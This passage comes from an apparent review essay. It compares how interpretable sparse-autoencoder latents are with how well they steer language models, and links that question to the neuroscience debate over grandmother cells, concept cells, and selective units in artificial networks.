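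They tested every description in two ways. The input test was a smaller version of Avrahamy and colleagues' test, with five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. For the output test, they amplified the unit while the model wrote, then did the same with two random units. A judge picked which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

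Descriptions based on inputs usually did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30%. Combining the two generally gave the best results on both tests, and one example shows why. Texts about business and competition activate a unit that promotes words related to war. Neither fact explains much alone, but together they suggest that the unit helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

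The team also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents of Gemma 2 2B. The descriptions were similar for 41 latents and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, either the two descriptions covered different parts of what the latent did, or the output description was more general. Since the team only included descriptions that had passed both tests, disagreements are probably more common among all latents.

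A unit's outputs can even help researchers find the inputs that activate it. In some of the autoencoders, up to 29% of latents were "dead", meaning they had never been active on the available texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the tokens that 1,850 dead latents promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the dead latents trained on the model's main stream of activity, but only 9% of those trained on the output of its neuron layers. Most of the successful prompts contained just one of these tokens after the marker that opens a text. A latent that was never active may therefore only have lacked the right input in the test texts.

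### Clear inputs with weak effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, asked how often a latent has both a clear input and a clear effect. They gave each latent they studied in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens at the top of the latent's vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they strongly amplified the latent after the words "In my experience," and measured how likely the model became to write one of the 20 tokens next.

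Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores were usually high and output scores close to zero, while in roughly the last third the pattern was reversed. In the middle layers, both scores were low. A latent in layer 8 of the smaller model that is active on "primary" has an input score of 0.822 but an output score of only 0.000005. One in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.808, and amplifying it makes the model write about hair.

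A latent can affect the output even if its output score is low. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "primary" latent moderately, the model wrote about a teacher, and when they amplified it further, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". The latent affects what comes next, but its score is low because the score only counts "primary" and similar tokens. A unit may also affect the output without promoting any particular token, as entropy neurons do.

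The scoring method also makes it unlikely that a latent will score high on both. It would usually have to be active on a word and then make the model write that word or a close relative again, and ordinary text seldom repeats words this way. The exceptions often involve common phrases. For example, one latent that scores high on both has "contact" at the top of its projection, and amplifying it makes the model write "lenses".

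The output score is still useful for choosing latents to steer with. On a benchmark that rates steered texts from 0 to 2, keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, gains of 86% and 21%. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement because it compares its results with the lower scores that the benchmark's creators had reported for unfiltered latents. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 1.07.

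Steering shows what a latent can do when researchers amplify it, whereas ablation shows what the model loses without it. A latent might steer the model well and still be redundant in normal use.

### Do more interpretable autoencoders steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each autoencoder an average automated interpretability score and an average steering score. Then they checked, for every pair of autoencoders, whether the more interpretable one also steered better.

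The reported Kendall's tau between the autoencoders' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298. Tau is the share of pairs where the two rankings agree minus the share where they disagree, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Interpretability therefore helps somewhat in predicting how well an autoencoder steers, but there are many exceptions.

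The relationship was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders:

| Average number of active latents (L0) | Kendall's tau | Pairs in which the more interpretable one steered better |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 autoencoders from three models, and only the result for 50 active latents is clearly distinguishable from chance. The pattern may still mean that interpretability is a better guide to steering when few latents are active at once.

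Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next token. The average steering scores for the three models, which had been between 0.13 and 0.17, rose to between 0.29 and 0.40. The size of the improvement was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (tau −0.069). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the latents that steer best.

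That conclusion goes further than the result, because the study compared interpretability with the percentage improvement from selecting latents, not with how well the selected latents steered. If the more interpretable autoencoders steered better before selection and all the autoencoders improved by similar percentages, the more interpretable ones would still steer better afterwards. The study also compared whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether the most interpretable latents within one autoencoder steer best.

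Researchers often choose autoencoder latents by ranking them by how strongly they are associated with a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several such rankings and found that using more of the top-ranked latents did not consistently improve steering. Some of these latents had little effect, and others pushed the model away from the concept.

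## What did the grandmother-cell debate in brain science establish?

Neuroscientists were debating what a neuron's selectivity means decades before anyone steered a language model. They could record from only a few neurons at a time and test them with only about a hundred pictures, so much of their debate is about what we can conclude from a neuron that responds to one thing out of a hundred.

### From gnostic neurons to grandmother cells

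*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the idea to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski. In 1967, Konorski predicted that the brain has single neurons for complex things such as faces, hands and places, and called them gnostic neurons. He knew that neurons respond to more and more complex patterns at successive stages of the visual cortex, and that some people lose the ability to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, after a brain injury.

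The name "grandmother cell" comes from a tall story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however she is shown. He removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still knows what a mother is and remembers the blintzes his mother cooked, but he has no idea of his own mother. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

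Even in the joke, thousands of neurons represent one person. Gross's definition also allows many grandmother cells for the same grandmother, as long as they all respond the same way, so losing one or two might make no difference.

Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) proposed a less extreme view, that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as what a word stands for. Barlow took faster firing to indicate greater certainty that the neuron's feature is present. According to Gross, he called these neurons "cardinal" cells because there are more cardinals than popes, and a percept needs several of these neurons.

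In the early 1970s, Gross and his colleagues reported neurons in monkeys that responded selectively to hands or faces. Even the most selective face neurons usually responded to several faces to varying degrees, which suggested that the brain uses a group of neurons to identify a particular face. Textbooks continued to use the grandmother cell mostly as a straw man.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

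The idea became harder to dismiss when *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported recordings from eight people with severe epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of the patients' seizures, and the electrodes also picked up activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. About a third of the 993 units recorded were single neurons, and the rest were small groups of neurons whose signals the team couldn't separate.

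Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, they saw three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response. A unit counted as responding if it fired at least twice and its activity was more than five standard deviations above its normal average.

Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to a particular person, building, animal or object across different pictures. The best-known one rarely fired until the patient saw pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. Its responses separated all seven of those pictures from the other 80 in the session, some of which showed her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her in costume as Catwoman, to a drawing of her and to her written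 name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. Eight of the 132 responsive units responded to pictures of a person or thing and to its written name, but to no other name.

One unit responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both as the Sydney Opera House, so the unit seems to have responded to what the patient thought the picture showed, rather than to a mixture of two buildings.

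These responses are far more abstract than those of AlexNet's butterfly unit, but the test was far smaller. Gale and colleagues could check for false alarms on 720,295 pictures of other things, compared with 80 for the Aniston neuron. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found neurons that each represent one thing. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things, and a session could cover only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. They also thought that if only one person or thing could activate a neuron, they would have been unlikely to find a picture that did so as quickly as they had.

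### Bowers's argument

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended grandmother cells in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). He started from localist models in psychology, which give each familiar item its own unit. A well-known example, the interactive activation model from 1981, recognises printed words using one unit for each word.

If the brain works like a localist model, some neurons should respond much more to one familiar item than to anything else. Researchers have found neurons that do. Bowers concluded that localist coding is biologically plausible, and that a single neuron's output can be interpreted without looking at the activity of other neurons.

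Bowers's claim is more modest than the popular picture of one neuron per grandmother. It covers only familiar items, because "no one ever claimed there were individual neurons for unfamiliar words". It also allows several neurons to code for the same item, and a neuron to respond weakly to similar items. On his account, the brain identifies an item only when the neuron's activity passes a threshold. In the interactive activation model, for example, the word "blur" strongly activates its own unit but also partly activates the unit for "blue". The important question for Bowers is therefore "whether the neuron codes for more than one thing", rather than whether it responds to more than one.

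### Can distributed coding produce the same neurons?

Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that selective neurons don't decide between localist and distributed theories, since distributed models can also represent an item with only a few active units. Networks tend to learn dense activity when similar inputs need similar outputs, because this helps them generalise. They tend to learn sparser activity for words and faces, where similar inputs can mean quite different things, which reduces interference.

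Some researchers in the debate distinguish between how many neurons respond to an item and how unrelated the items are that one neuron responds to. Their example of a sparse code that mixes unrelated things comes from rats and mice, in which the same hippocampal neuron can respond to completely different places in two very similar environments.

Researchers could easily mistake a distributed code for a localist one, as a model in Collins and Jin's *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* shows. The model, taken from earlier work by Hopfield, describes each person by 50 properties, such as their name, with 20 possible values each. Each value has its own neuron, for 1,000 neurons in all, so no neuron represents a particular person. If the values are equally common, each neuron is active for one person in 20. If we test ten people, about 79% of the neurons that respond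 to anyone will respond to exactly one of the ten, and all of those would look like grandmother cells. If we test 100 people, only about 3% will respond to exactly one.

Bowers told Discover (2009) it was striking that researchers could find a neuron that responded to only one face out of a hundred. This is good evidence against a code in which each neuron responds to most faces, or even to one in 20, but not against a sparser distributed code. At the usual 95% confidence level, a neuron that responded to one face and to none of 99 others could still respond to about 3% of all faces, which is about 150 people for someone who knows 5,000 faces.

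Plaut and McClelland also questioned the difference between responding to something and coding for it. They suggested that Bowers's claim is really about where knowledge is stored. If we remove the unit for "time" from the interactive activation model, the model loses the knowledge that "time" is a word, because only that unit's connections stored it. But recordings measure activity, and selective activity can arise even when knowledge is spread over many connections. So we can't infer where knowledge is stored from a neuron's selective responses.

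Finally, a representation is localist or distributed only relative to some set of items. The letter units in the interactive activation model are localist for letters but distributed for words, since each word activates several units and each unit responds to many words. InceptionV1's curve neurons are likewise distributed when the items are objects instead of curves.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, likewise doubt that researchers can use recordings to sort neurons neatly into grandmother, localist and distributed types. They place all three on a continuum and propose measuring how sparse the activity is. Measuring sparseness avoids arguments about definitions, but it can't show whether a neuron's few preferred items are related, which matters more for interpretation.

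### How many things does each neuron respond to?

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, tried to estimate how many items a neuron responds to from tests of only a few. They use *a* for the fraction of all the items a person can recognise that activate the neuron. A strict grandmother cell responds to only one item, so if the person can recognise U items, *a* = 1/U.

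Suppose a neuron responds to s of the S pictures tested. Starting from the assumption that every value of a is equally likely, Bayes's theorem gives the probability density

f(a | s) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. One neuron reveals little. Even if it responds to none of 88 pictures, the average of this distribution is 1.1%, which would be hundreds of items for anyone who can recognise 30,000. The team therefore extended the calculation to all the neurons recorded in a session and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions.

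With the 2005 study's threshold of five standard deviations, the average estimate of a was 0.54%, and the most likely value was 0.23%. A threshold of three standard deviations gave an average of 1.2%. The team concluded that the true value was probably between 0.2% and 1%. A cruder calculation from the 2005 figures gives a similar result. About 13% of the units were responsive, and those responded to an average of 2.8% of pictures, so about 0.37% of all unit-picture pairs produced a response.

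Waydo and colleagues then assumed that an adult can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 objects. A neuron that responds to 0.54% of them would respond to roughly 50–150 objects. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so each object would activate about five million of them.

The number of responsive units also looks too high for strict grandmother cells. An average session had about 42 units and 88 pictures. If each unit responded to just one of 10,000 items, we would expect about 0.4 responsive units per session, but the team found 7.9.

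Bowers suggested that the 50–150 items might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland answered that this would mean the world contains far too few items. If a neuron responds to only one item, and that item is 0.2% of all items, there can be only 500 items in total.

Waydo and colleagues discuss other weaknesses in the estimate. The patients knew many of the people and places in the pictures, which probably produced more responses than unfamiliar pictures would have. An electrode may also be close enough to detect 120–140 neurons, yet researchers typically identify between one and five, because most stay silent. If the silent neurons respond only to items that weren't shown, the true average is much lower. The team therefore calls its result an upper bound. Adding 30 silent neurons for every recorded one would reduce the estimate from 50–150 items to between two and five.

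However, some of the recorded neurons may have nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive ones raises the estimate from 0.54% to 0.9%. The neurons might also signal that the patient has seen something recently. If so, the relevant set might contain only a few hundred items, and each neuron might respond to just one or a few.

The calculation also assumes that all neurons are equally sparse. At a sparseness of 0.54%, an average session should have had 15.9 responsive units, each responding to about 1.3 pictures. It actually had half as many, and together they responded to 16.4 different pictures, an average of at least two each. Waydo and colleagues consider the overall fit very good, but we would expect this difference if a few neurons respond to many things and most respond to very few. It could also arise if some of the pictures showed the same person,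 since the calculation treats the pictures as independent.

Collins and Jin instead fitted the data with two groups of neurons. They assigned fewer than 5% of the detected neurons to a group with a distributed code, and found that the rest could be grandmother cells. Allowing for silent neurons, they calculated that the grandmother cells could represent 100,000 or more categories. They also argue that a localist system would need a distributed one to supply its input, so finding some broadly tuned neurons isn't evidence against a localist system. The recordings are therefore compatible with grandmother cells, but only if most grandmother cells are among the neurons that almost never fire.

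### Bowers's answer: test familiar things

Bowers's main complaint in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* is that critics keep rejecting a theory nobody holds. His example is a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao, who showed unfamiliar human faces to monkeys. They found neurons that each responded to one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", with a pattern over about 200 neurons representing each face, and took this as evidence against neurons for individual faces. Tsao also said in an interview that the brain couldn't have a specialised cell for each of the six billion people on Earth.

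The grandmother-cell theory doesn't predict a neuron for a stranger's face, so there is no reason to expect a monkey to have one for an unfamiliar human, or a human to have one for an unfamiliar monkey. Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) make the same point in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, arguing that the issue is how the brain identifies familiar stimuli.

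They are right about what such experiments can rule out. But this doesn't answer the sampling argument, because Waydo and colleagues used pictures of celebrities, landmarks and the patients' own relatives, and estimated the total from the number of objects an adult can recognise.

It also leaves open what counts as one familiar thing. Plaut and McClelland doubted that anyone has a neuron for a particular tulip in a vase on McClelland's dining table, or for a piece of toast that Bowers once had for breakfast. Bowers replied in 2010 that a neuron for tulips in general would be enough, unless McClelland could tell that tulip from others.

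This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Plaut and McClelland had already objected that however finely a localist divides tulips into kinds, some situation will require a further distinction that a single unit can't represent. A localist could give every encounter with a piece of toast its own neuron, but recognising a new piece would then depend on many neurons together, which is no longer localist coding. Even people interested in grandmother cells disagree about the definition. A commenter on Bowers's post argued that a grandmother is one particular person, not a category, so a neuron for any category, however narrow, isn't a grandmother cell.

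### Which step needs a neuron to respond to only one thing?

Bowers's conclusions need different kinds of evidence. The table adds another conclusion, which he needs for selective neurons to favour his theory over its rival.

| Claim | What it requires | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Localist models predict highly selective neurons | Each neuron has a preferred item | True by design |
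| The brain contains such neurons | A preferred item among those tested | Well supported |
| Localist coding is biologically plausible | Recordings don't contradict it | Supported, if most grandmother cells are nearly silent |
| Selective neurons favour localist over distributed coding | Distributed coding predicts fewer of them | True of dense codes, but not of sparse ones |
| One neuron's output identifies an item | Above some threshold, the neuron responds to nothing else | Not shown |

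Biological plausibility is a modest conclusion. *The Value of Failure in Science*, an essay on the history of the grandmother-cell idea, argues that showing that something is possible is too weak a standard of success. But plausibility is enough to answer the people Bowers was addressing, who had dismissed localist models as biologically impossible.

The claim about interpreting one neuron is much stronger. Suppose a person can recognise 20,000 items and a neuron responds equally strongly to 100 of them, including Jennifer Aniston. When the neuron fires, 100 items remain possible. If a second such neuron with an unrelated set of items also fires, an average of only 0.5 wrong items fit both. If a third fires, the average falls to 0.0025. The brain could therefore identify Aniston reliably from a few neurons, even though none of them responds only to her. Quian Quiroga and colleagues describe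 the neurons they recorded in much this way, as a sparse code in which a very small number of neurons is enough to identify a person.

A researcher who tested this neuron with 88 unrelated familiar pictures would probably mislabel it, because about 80% of the neurons of this kind that responded at all would respond to exactly one picture.

Testing the neuron on additional familiar items would distinguish the two theories. If it responds to about 0.5% of familiar items, it would respond to about five of 1,000 new ones, with only a 0.7% chance of responding to none. A grandmother cell for Aniston would not respond to any of them above its threshold. However, showing 1,000 items at the pace of the 2005 study would take five to six hours, and recording conditions can change within a few hours.

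A second item would settle the matter only if it were unrelated to the first and produced about as strong a response, because Bowers's theory allows weaker responses to similar things. It can also be hard to tell whether two items are related. Collins and Jin point out that a neuron might represent the memory of an event and respond to everyone who was there. The responses would seem arbitrary to someone who didn't know about the event, much as the Opera House unit's would to someone who didn't know about the patient's mistake.

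Lettvin's operation would not distinguish the two theories, because both predict that Portnoy would forget his mother and remember nearly everything else. If each item activates a random 0.54% of neurons, removing every neuron that responds to his mother would remove only about 0.54% of those that respond to his father. To tell the theories apart, the surgeon would have to find out what else the removed neurons had responded to.

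### Concept cells and neurons described in words

Researchers now usually call cells like the Aniston neuron "concept cells". Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, discusses whether they fit Konorski's idea and emphasises their role in forming memories. Recent evidence suggests that the sparseness of the code depends on what the brain is doing. In *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025), researchers recorded neurons while people tried to recognise items they had seen earlier. Signs of sparse coding appeared only in the hippocampus, and only for remembered items that had increased firing when people first saw them.

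*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) analyzed recordings of 721 hippocampal neurons from 24 people and found that information about five broad categories of picture was distributed across groups of neurons. This seems to conflict with evidence of sparse coding, but both results can be true, since the same neurons can code sparsely for individual remembered items and in a distributed way for categories.

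*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether single neurons are interpretable. It covers 438 monkey neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a middle one. The team used "digital twins", neural networks trained to predict each neuron's response to a picture, to test 1.2 million images per neuron. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, read captions of the 15 images with the strongest predicted responses and wrote a short description. An image generator then made new pictures from the description, and the team moved, rotated and resized them to suit the neuron.

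For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, and the same share of V1 neurons, the best new picture produced a stronger predicted response than 95% of natural images. When the team adjusted random images in the same way, only 8.8% of the V4 neurons reached that level. The V1 descriptions mostly concerned the angle, spacing and contrast of edges, while the V4 descriptions combined shape, colour and texture. One V4 neuron preferred shiny, eye-like shapes.

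Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked less consistently. Among neurons with enough normal activity to test, 97.6% of V4 neurons responded less to the new pictures than to 95% of natural images, but only 56.6% of V1 neurons did. The team suggests that language may be too coarse to describe some of the simple patterns that V1 neurons represent.

Lad and colleagues say that their results don't resolve the debate over single neurons, but that interpretable neurons seem more common than researchers previously thought. Their test checks only whether a description can produce at least one picture that strongly activates the neuron, so it can't reveal anything the description left out. They also tested the new pictures on the digital twins rather than on the monkeys.

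Still, a neuron didn't have to be narrowly tuned, like a grandmother cell, for a short description to predict something that strongly activates it. By the team's measure, 166 of the 205 V4 neurons were not sparse. Only eight V4 neurons failed the test for strong activation, so at least 158 of those 166 (95%) must have passed.

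## Do deep networks contain grandmother cells?

Waydo and colleagues had to estimate how many things a neuron responds to because they couldn't show a patient everything the patient might recognise. But if a small artificial network has a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, researchers can present all of them and see whether any unit responds to just one word or just one letter.

Jeffrey Bowers, who had defended the idea of grandmother cells in the brain, worked with three colleagues to look for them in networks trained to remember words. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) reports that some units came to represent a single letter or word. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) gives the example of a unit that responded selectively to "cot". Such units appeared when the network had to remember several words at once. When it had to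 remember only one word at a time, each unit responded to many different words, according to a University of Bristol press release about the study, *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014).

### Why several words at once make a difference

The team's explanation is the superposition catastrophe. Suppose a network uses the code described earlier, in which each of six items activates its own pair out of four neurons. If RACHEL activates neurons 1 and 2, and MONICA activates neurons 3 and 4, then holding both names in memory activates all four. The two names that use pairs 1–3 and 2–4 would produce the same pattern, as would the two that use 1–4 and 2–3, so the pattern doesn't identify which names are in memory. Giving each name its own neuron avoids this ambiguity.

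The superposition catastrophe happens when features occur together and the network can no longer separate them. It differs from superposition in Elhage and colleagues' sense, which is a way of storing more features than a layer has dimensions and works well as long as the features rarely occur together. In memory tasks, they routinely do. In the networks described next, a given letter appears in 10% of single words but in about 61% of nine-word lists.

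Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, studied when selective units appear. Their words had three parts (a first consonant, a vowel and a last consonant) with ten options for each, which makes 1,000 possible words. The network had one input unit and one output unit for each of these 30 "letters", and 200 hidden units in between. It learned to repeat either single words or lists of up to nine words, from a vocabulary of 30 or 300. The team then presented all 1,000 words and scored each hidden unit for each letter:

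selectivity = lowest activation among words with the letter − highest activation among words without it

This measure is much stricter than class selectivity. A score above zero means some threshold perfectly separates the two groups of words. The AlexNet butterfly unit would score below zero because some monarchs don't activate it at all.

| Training | Recall of new words | Units with a score above 0.5 |
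|---|---|---|
| Single words, vocabulary of 30 | 81% | 0 |
| Single words, vocabulary of 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists, vocabulary of 30 | Very poor | 0 |
| Lists, vocabulary of 300 | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

Holding several words at once wasn't enough by itself to produce selective units. Bowers and colleagues think that with only 30 words, the network could resolve an ambiguous mixture by picking the familiar words that fitted it best, which would also explain why it failed on new words. With 300 words, too many combinations fitted the same mixture, so the network had to represent the letters separately. Task difficulty doesn't explain the result, because no selective units appeared when the team cut the hidden layer to ten units, even though single words then took ten million training trials to learn.

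One reason for caution is that the network received each letter on its own input unit, so a hidden unit for "k" only had to preserve a distinction the researchers had built in. When the team reran an older network in which each letter was a pattern across several input units, none of its hidden units scored above 0.5. But that network also had a vocabulary of only 25 letters, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The "cot" unit is better evidence because "cot" is a combination of letters.

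The letter units also weren't especially narrow. Each letter occurs in a tenth of the possible words, so a perfect letter unit is active on 10% of them. An average word strongly activated 14% of the hidden units in the network with letter units, and 20% in the network trained on lists from the small vocabulary, where no unit had a clear meaning. Activity was only slightly sparser in the network with interpretable units, so someone who measured only activation frequency could easily have missed the difference.

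### Removing the letter units

Bowers and colleagues then removed the selective units one at a time. Removing one of the 29 units that were active when their letter was present made the network fail, on average, on 25% of the words containing that letter and on almost none of the others. The effect varied a great deal between units. Of the two units that represented "i", removing the one with a selectivity of 0.42 made the network fail on every word with an "i", while removing the one with a selectivity of 0.99 had no effect.

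If anything, the more selective units mattered less on average. Removing one of the 14 units with a selectivity of at least 0.5 caused failures on about 16% of the relevant words, compared with 33% for the 15 less selective units. Some of the selective units had a duplicate that may have taken over. But the network still worked without its only unit for "x", which had a selectivity of 0.86, so it must also have represented "x" in some other way.

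Bowers and colleagues point out that grandmother-cell theories don't predict an effect from removing one neuron, since a brain would need several copies of each grandmother cell. That is a fair reply, but then removing single units can't refute these theories. Removing all the copies of a unit together would be a better test.

### Faces, cats and Donald Trump

Selective units can also appear in networks that don't have to hold several items at once. In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) trained networks that received one input at a time. They paired random input patterns with random outputs under 36 conditions, with ten runs of each, and found no selective units. They also found none when ten random patterns shared each output. But selective units appeared when the inputs were photographs of faces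 and several photographs of one person had to produce the same output. In one such network, 16 of 500 hidden units each responded to one person. Vankov and Bowers say they don't yet understand exactly which conditions are necessary.

In larger networks, the best-known early claim was the "cat neuron". Le and colleagues (2012) trained a network on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube videos and found a neuron that responded to cat faces, along with others for human faces and bodies. They linked the work to the idea of grandmother neurons. With the best threshold, the cat neuron classified about 75% of test images correctly as cat or not cat, but always answering "no cat" would have been right about 65% of the time. The network had learned something about cats without labels, which was remarkable, but the neuron was far from responding only to cats.

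In *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (2017), Bowers argues more generally that deep networks often learn localist representations. He cites dozens of studies that found highly selective units, some of which used activation maximisation. He later worked on the AlexNet study, which cast doubt on that kind of evidence. Gale and colleagues write that some researchers report grandmother cells, others claim only object detectors, and others emphasise distributed representations.

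In CLIP, the model that links images to text, Goh and colleagues (2021) found neurons that look more like the Jennifer Aniston neuron. One responds to photographs of a spider, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Another responds most strongly to Donald Trump, including caricatures and his written name, and more weakly to some of his associates, such as Mike Pence. The Daily Dot reported that Chris Olah, who worked on the study, later said on a podcast that a Trump neuron had appeared in every network his team examined. Bowers's theory would allow the weaker responses to associates, as long as they stay below the level that signals Trump. The Spider-Man neuron is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a spider and a superhero are different things, even if their names are closely connected.

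### One neuron for Barack Obama

The superposition catastrophe is probably less of a problem for modern language models than for Bowers's networks. Language models keep separate activations for every token, so they don't have to represent a whole list of words in the same units. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, nevertheless found neurons that they call entity cells and compare to grandmother cells.

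They tested seven models and got their clearest results from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. From a collection of factual questions, they chose 200 popular "entities", including people, places and films. For each one, they put the name into short prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. To make neurons comparable, they converted each activation into z, the number of standard deviations above or below that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

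stability = (mean of z)² / standard deviation of z

A neuron scores highly if its response to the name is strong and varies little across prompts. For example, a neuron with an average z of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, but one with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 72. The team took the top-scoring neuron for each entity as that entity's candidate cell.

For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5, out of 28. Yona and colleagues think these layers help turn different ways of writing a name into one representation of the entity. But the score may also be biased towards early layers. The prompts differ only in the words before the name, and early layers have mixed little information from those words into the activity at the name, so neurons there should vary less from prompt to prompt.

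To test whether the model uses these neurons, the team multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor lowered gradually from 1 to −3. When the factor for the Obama neuron reached −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama had fallen from 1 to 0.123, on a scale anchored by its answers about unfamiliar names, while its score for Trump was still 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this suppression test, which required a substantial loss of recall for the matching entity without general damage to the model.

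They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and setting the model's activity at X to an average over many entities. They then set one neuron to an amplified version of its usual value for the missing entity. Of the 262 questions about the 131 entities, they used the 109 that the model answered correctly when it saw the real name. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

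Activating the right neuron produced a correct answer in 63.3% of cases, compared with only 1.8% when using the average alone or another entity's neuron. One neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities in this part of the test, and activating five raised the number only to 42. So when this method works, it usually needs only one neuron. For nearly half of the entities, it failed even with five.

### Is it a neuron for Madrid or for "Madrid"?

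These effects are striking, but a grandmother cell must also respond much less, or not at all, to everything else. The stability score doesn't measure this, because it uses only prompts about one entity. The generic prompts don't help much, because the team recorded activity at the last token, which in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" is the word "in". A neuron that responded equally to every capital city could therefore exceed this baseline and rank first for Paris. The formula also squares the mean, so a neuron that is consistently less active than usual can score highly.

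The complete list of neurons gives some indirect evidence of selectivity. The 200 entities have 197 different top neurons, whereas if general neurons for cities or people often ranked first, the same ones would appear repeatedly. The Trump result also suggests that the Obama neuron is not very active for Trump, since multiplying an inactive neuron's activation by −3 changes very little. However, the list would not show whether a neuron that ranks first for one entity also ranks second for fifty others.

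The list also contains three pairs of entities that share a neuron:

- Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, a football club
- Japan and the Empire of Japan
- Troy and Helen of Troy

The names in each pair end in the same word ("Madrid", "Japan" or "Troy"), and the team recorded the activations at that word. The obvious explanation is that the neurons respond to these words. Mexico and New Mexico, the only other pair on the list that ends in the same word, have different neurons, so the last word doesn't always determine the neuron. Still, suppressing a single neuron impaired recall about both the city of Madrid and the football club. The Troy neuron passed the suppression test for Troy but not for Helen of Troy, so its apparent role depends partly on which name researchers start from.

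Many of the film titles on the list are also ordinary words. A prompt such as "The origin of Seven" doesn't indicate that *Seven* is a film, so the top-ranked neuron may well represent the number. That neuron still passed the suppression test, as did the neurons for *Frozen*, *Cars* and *Up*.

Yona and colleagues' strongest evidence is that the same neuron often ranks first when a name is written differently. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, "FBI" shared one with the full name, and "Paris" kept its neuron across several writing systems. At least in these examples, the neurons must respond to something more abstract than spelling, because a neuron that only recognised a string of letters would not respond to such different forms.

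These neurons could still respond to a name rather than to the thing it names. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues distinguish variability, where one entity has several names, from ambiguity, where several entities share a name. Yona and colleagues tested variability. To test ambiguity, they would have to compare the Paris neuron's response to the French capital with its response to Paris, Texas, or to the Trojan prince. If it responds equally to all three, it is responding to the name, including its foreign spellings, rather than to the French capital.

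### How strong is the causal evidence?

Yona and colleagues describe the suppression test as evidence that the neurons are necessary. However, a factor of −3 reverses a neuron's normal contribution and triples it, whereas ordinary ablation would remove the contribution with a factor of zero. The loss at −3 therefore doesn't show how much the model would lose at zero. If other neurons also supply the information that Obama is the subject, the model might still perform well with one neuron removed but not with that neuron's contribution reversed.

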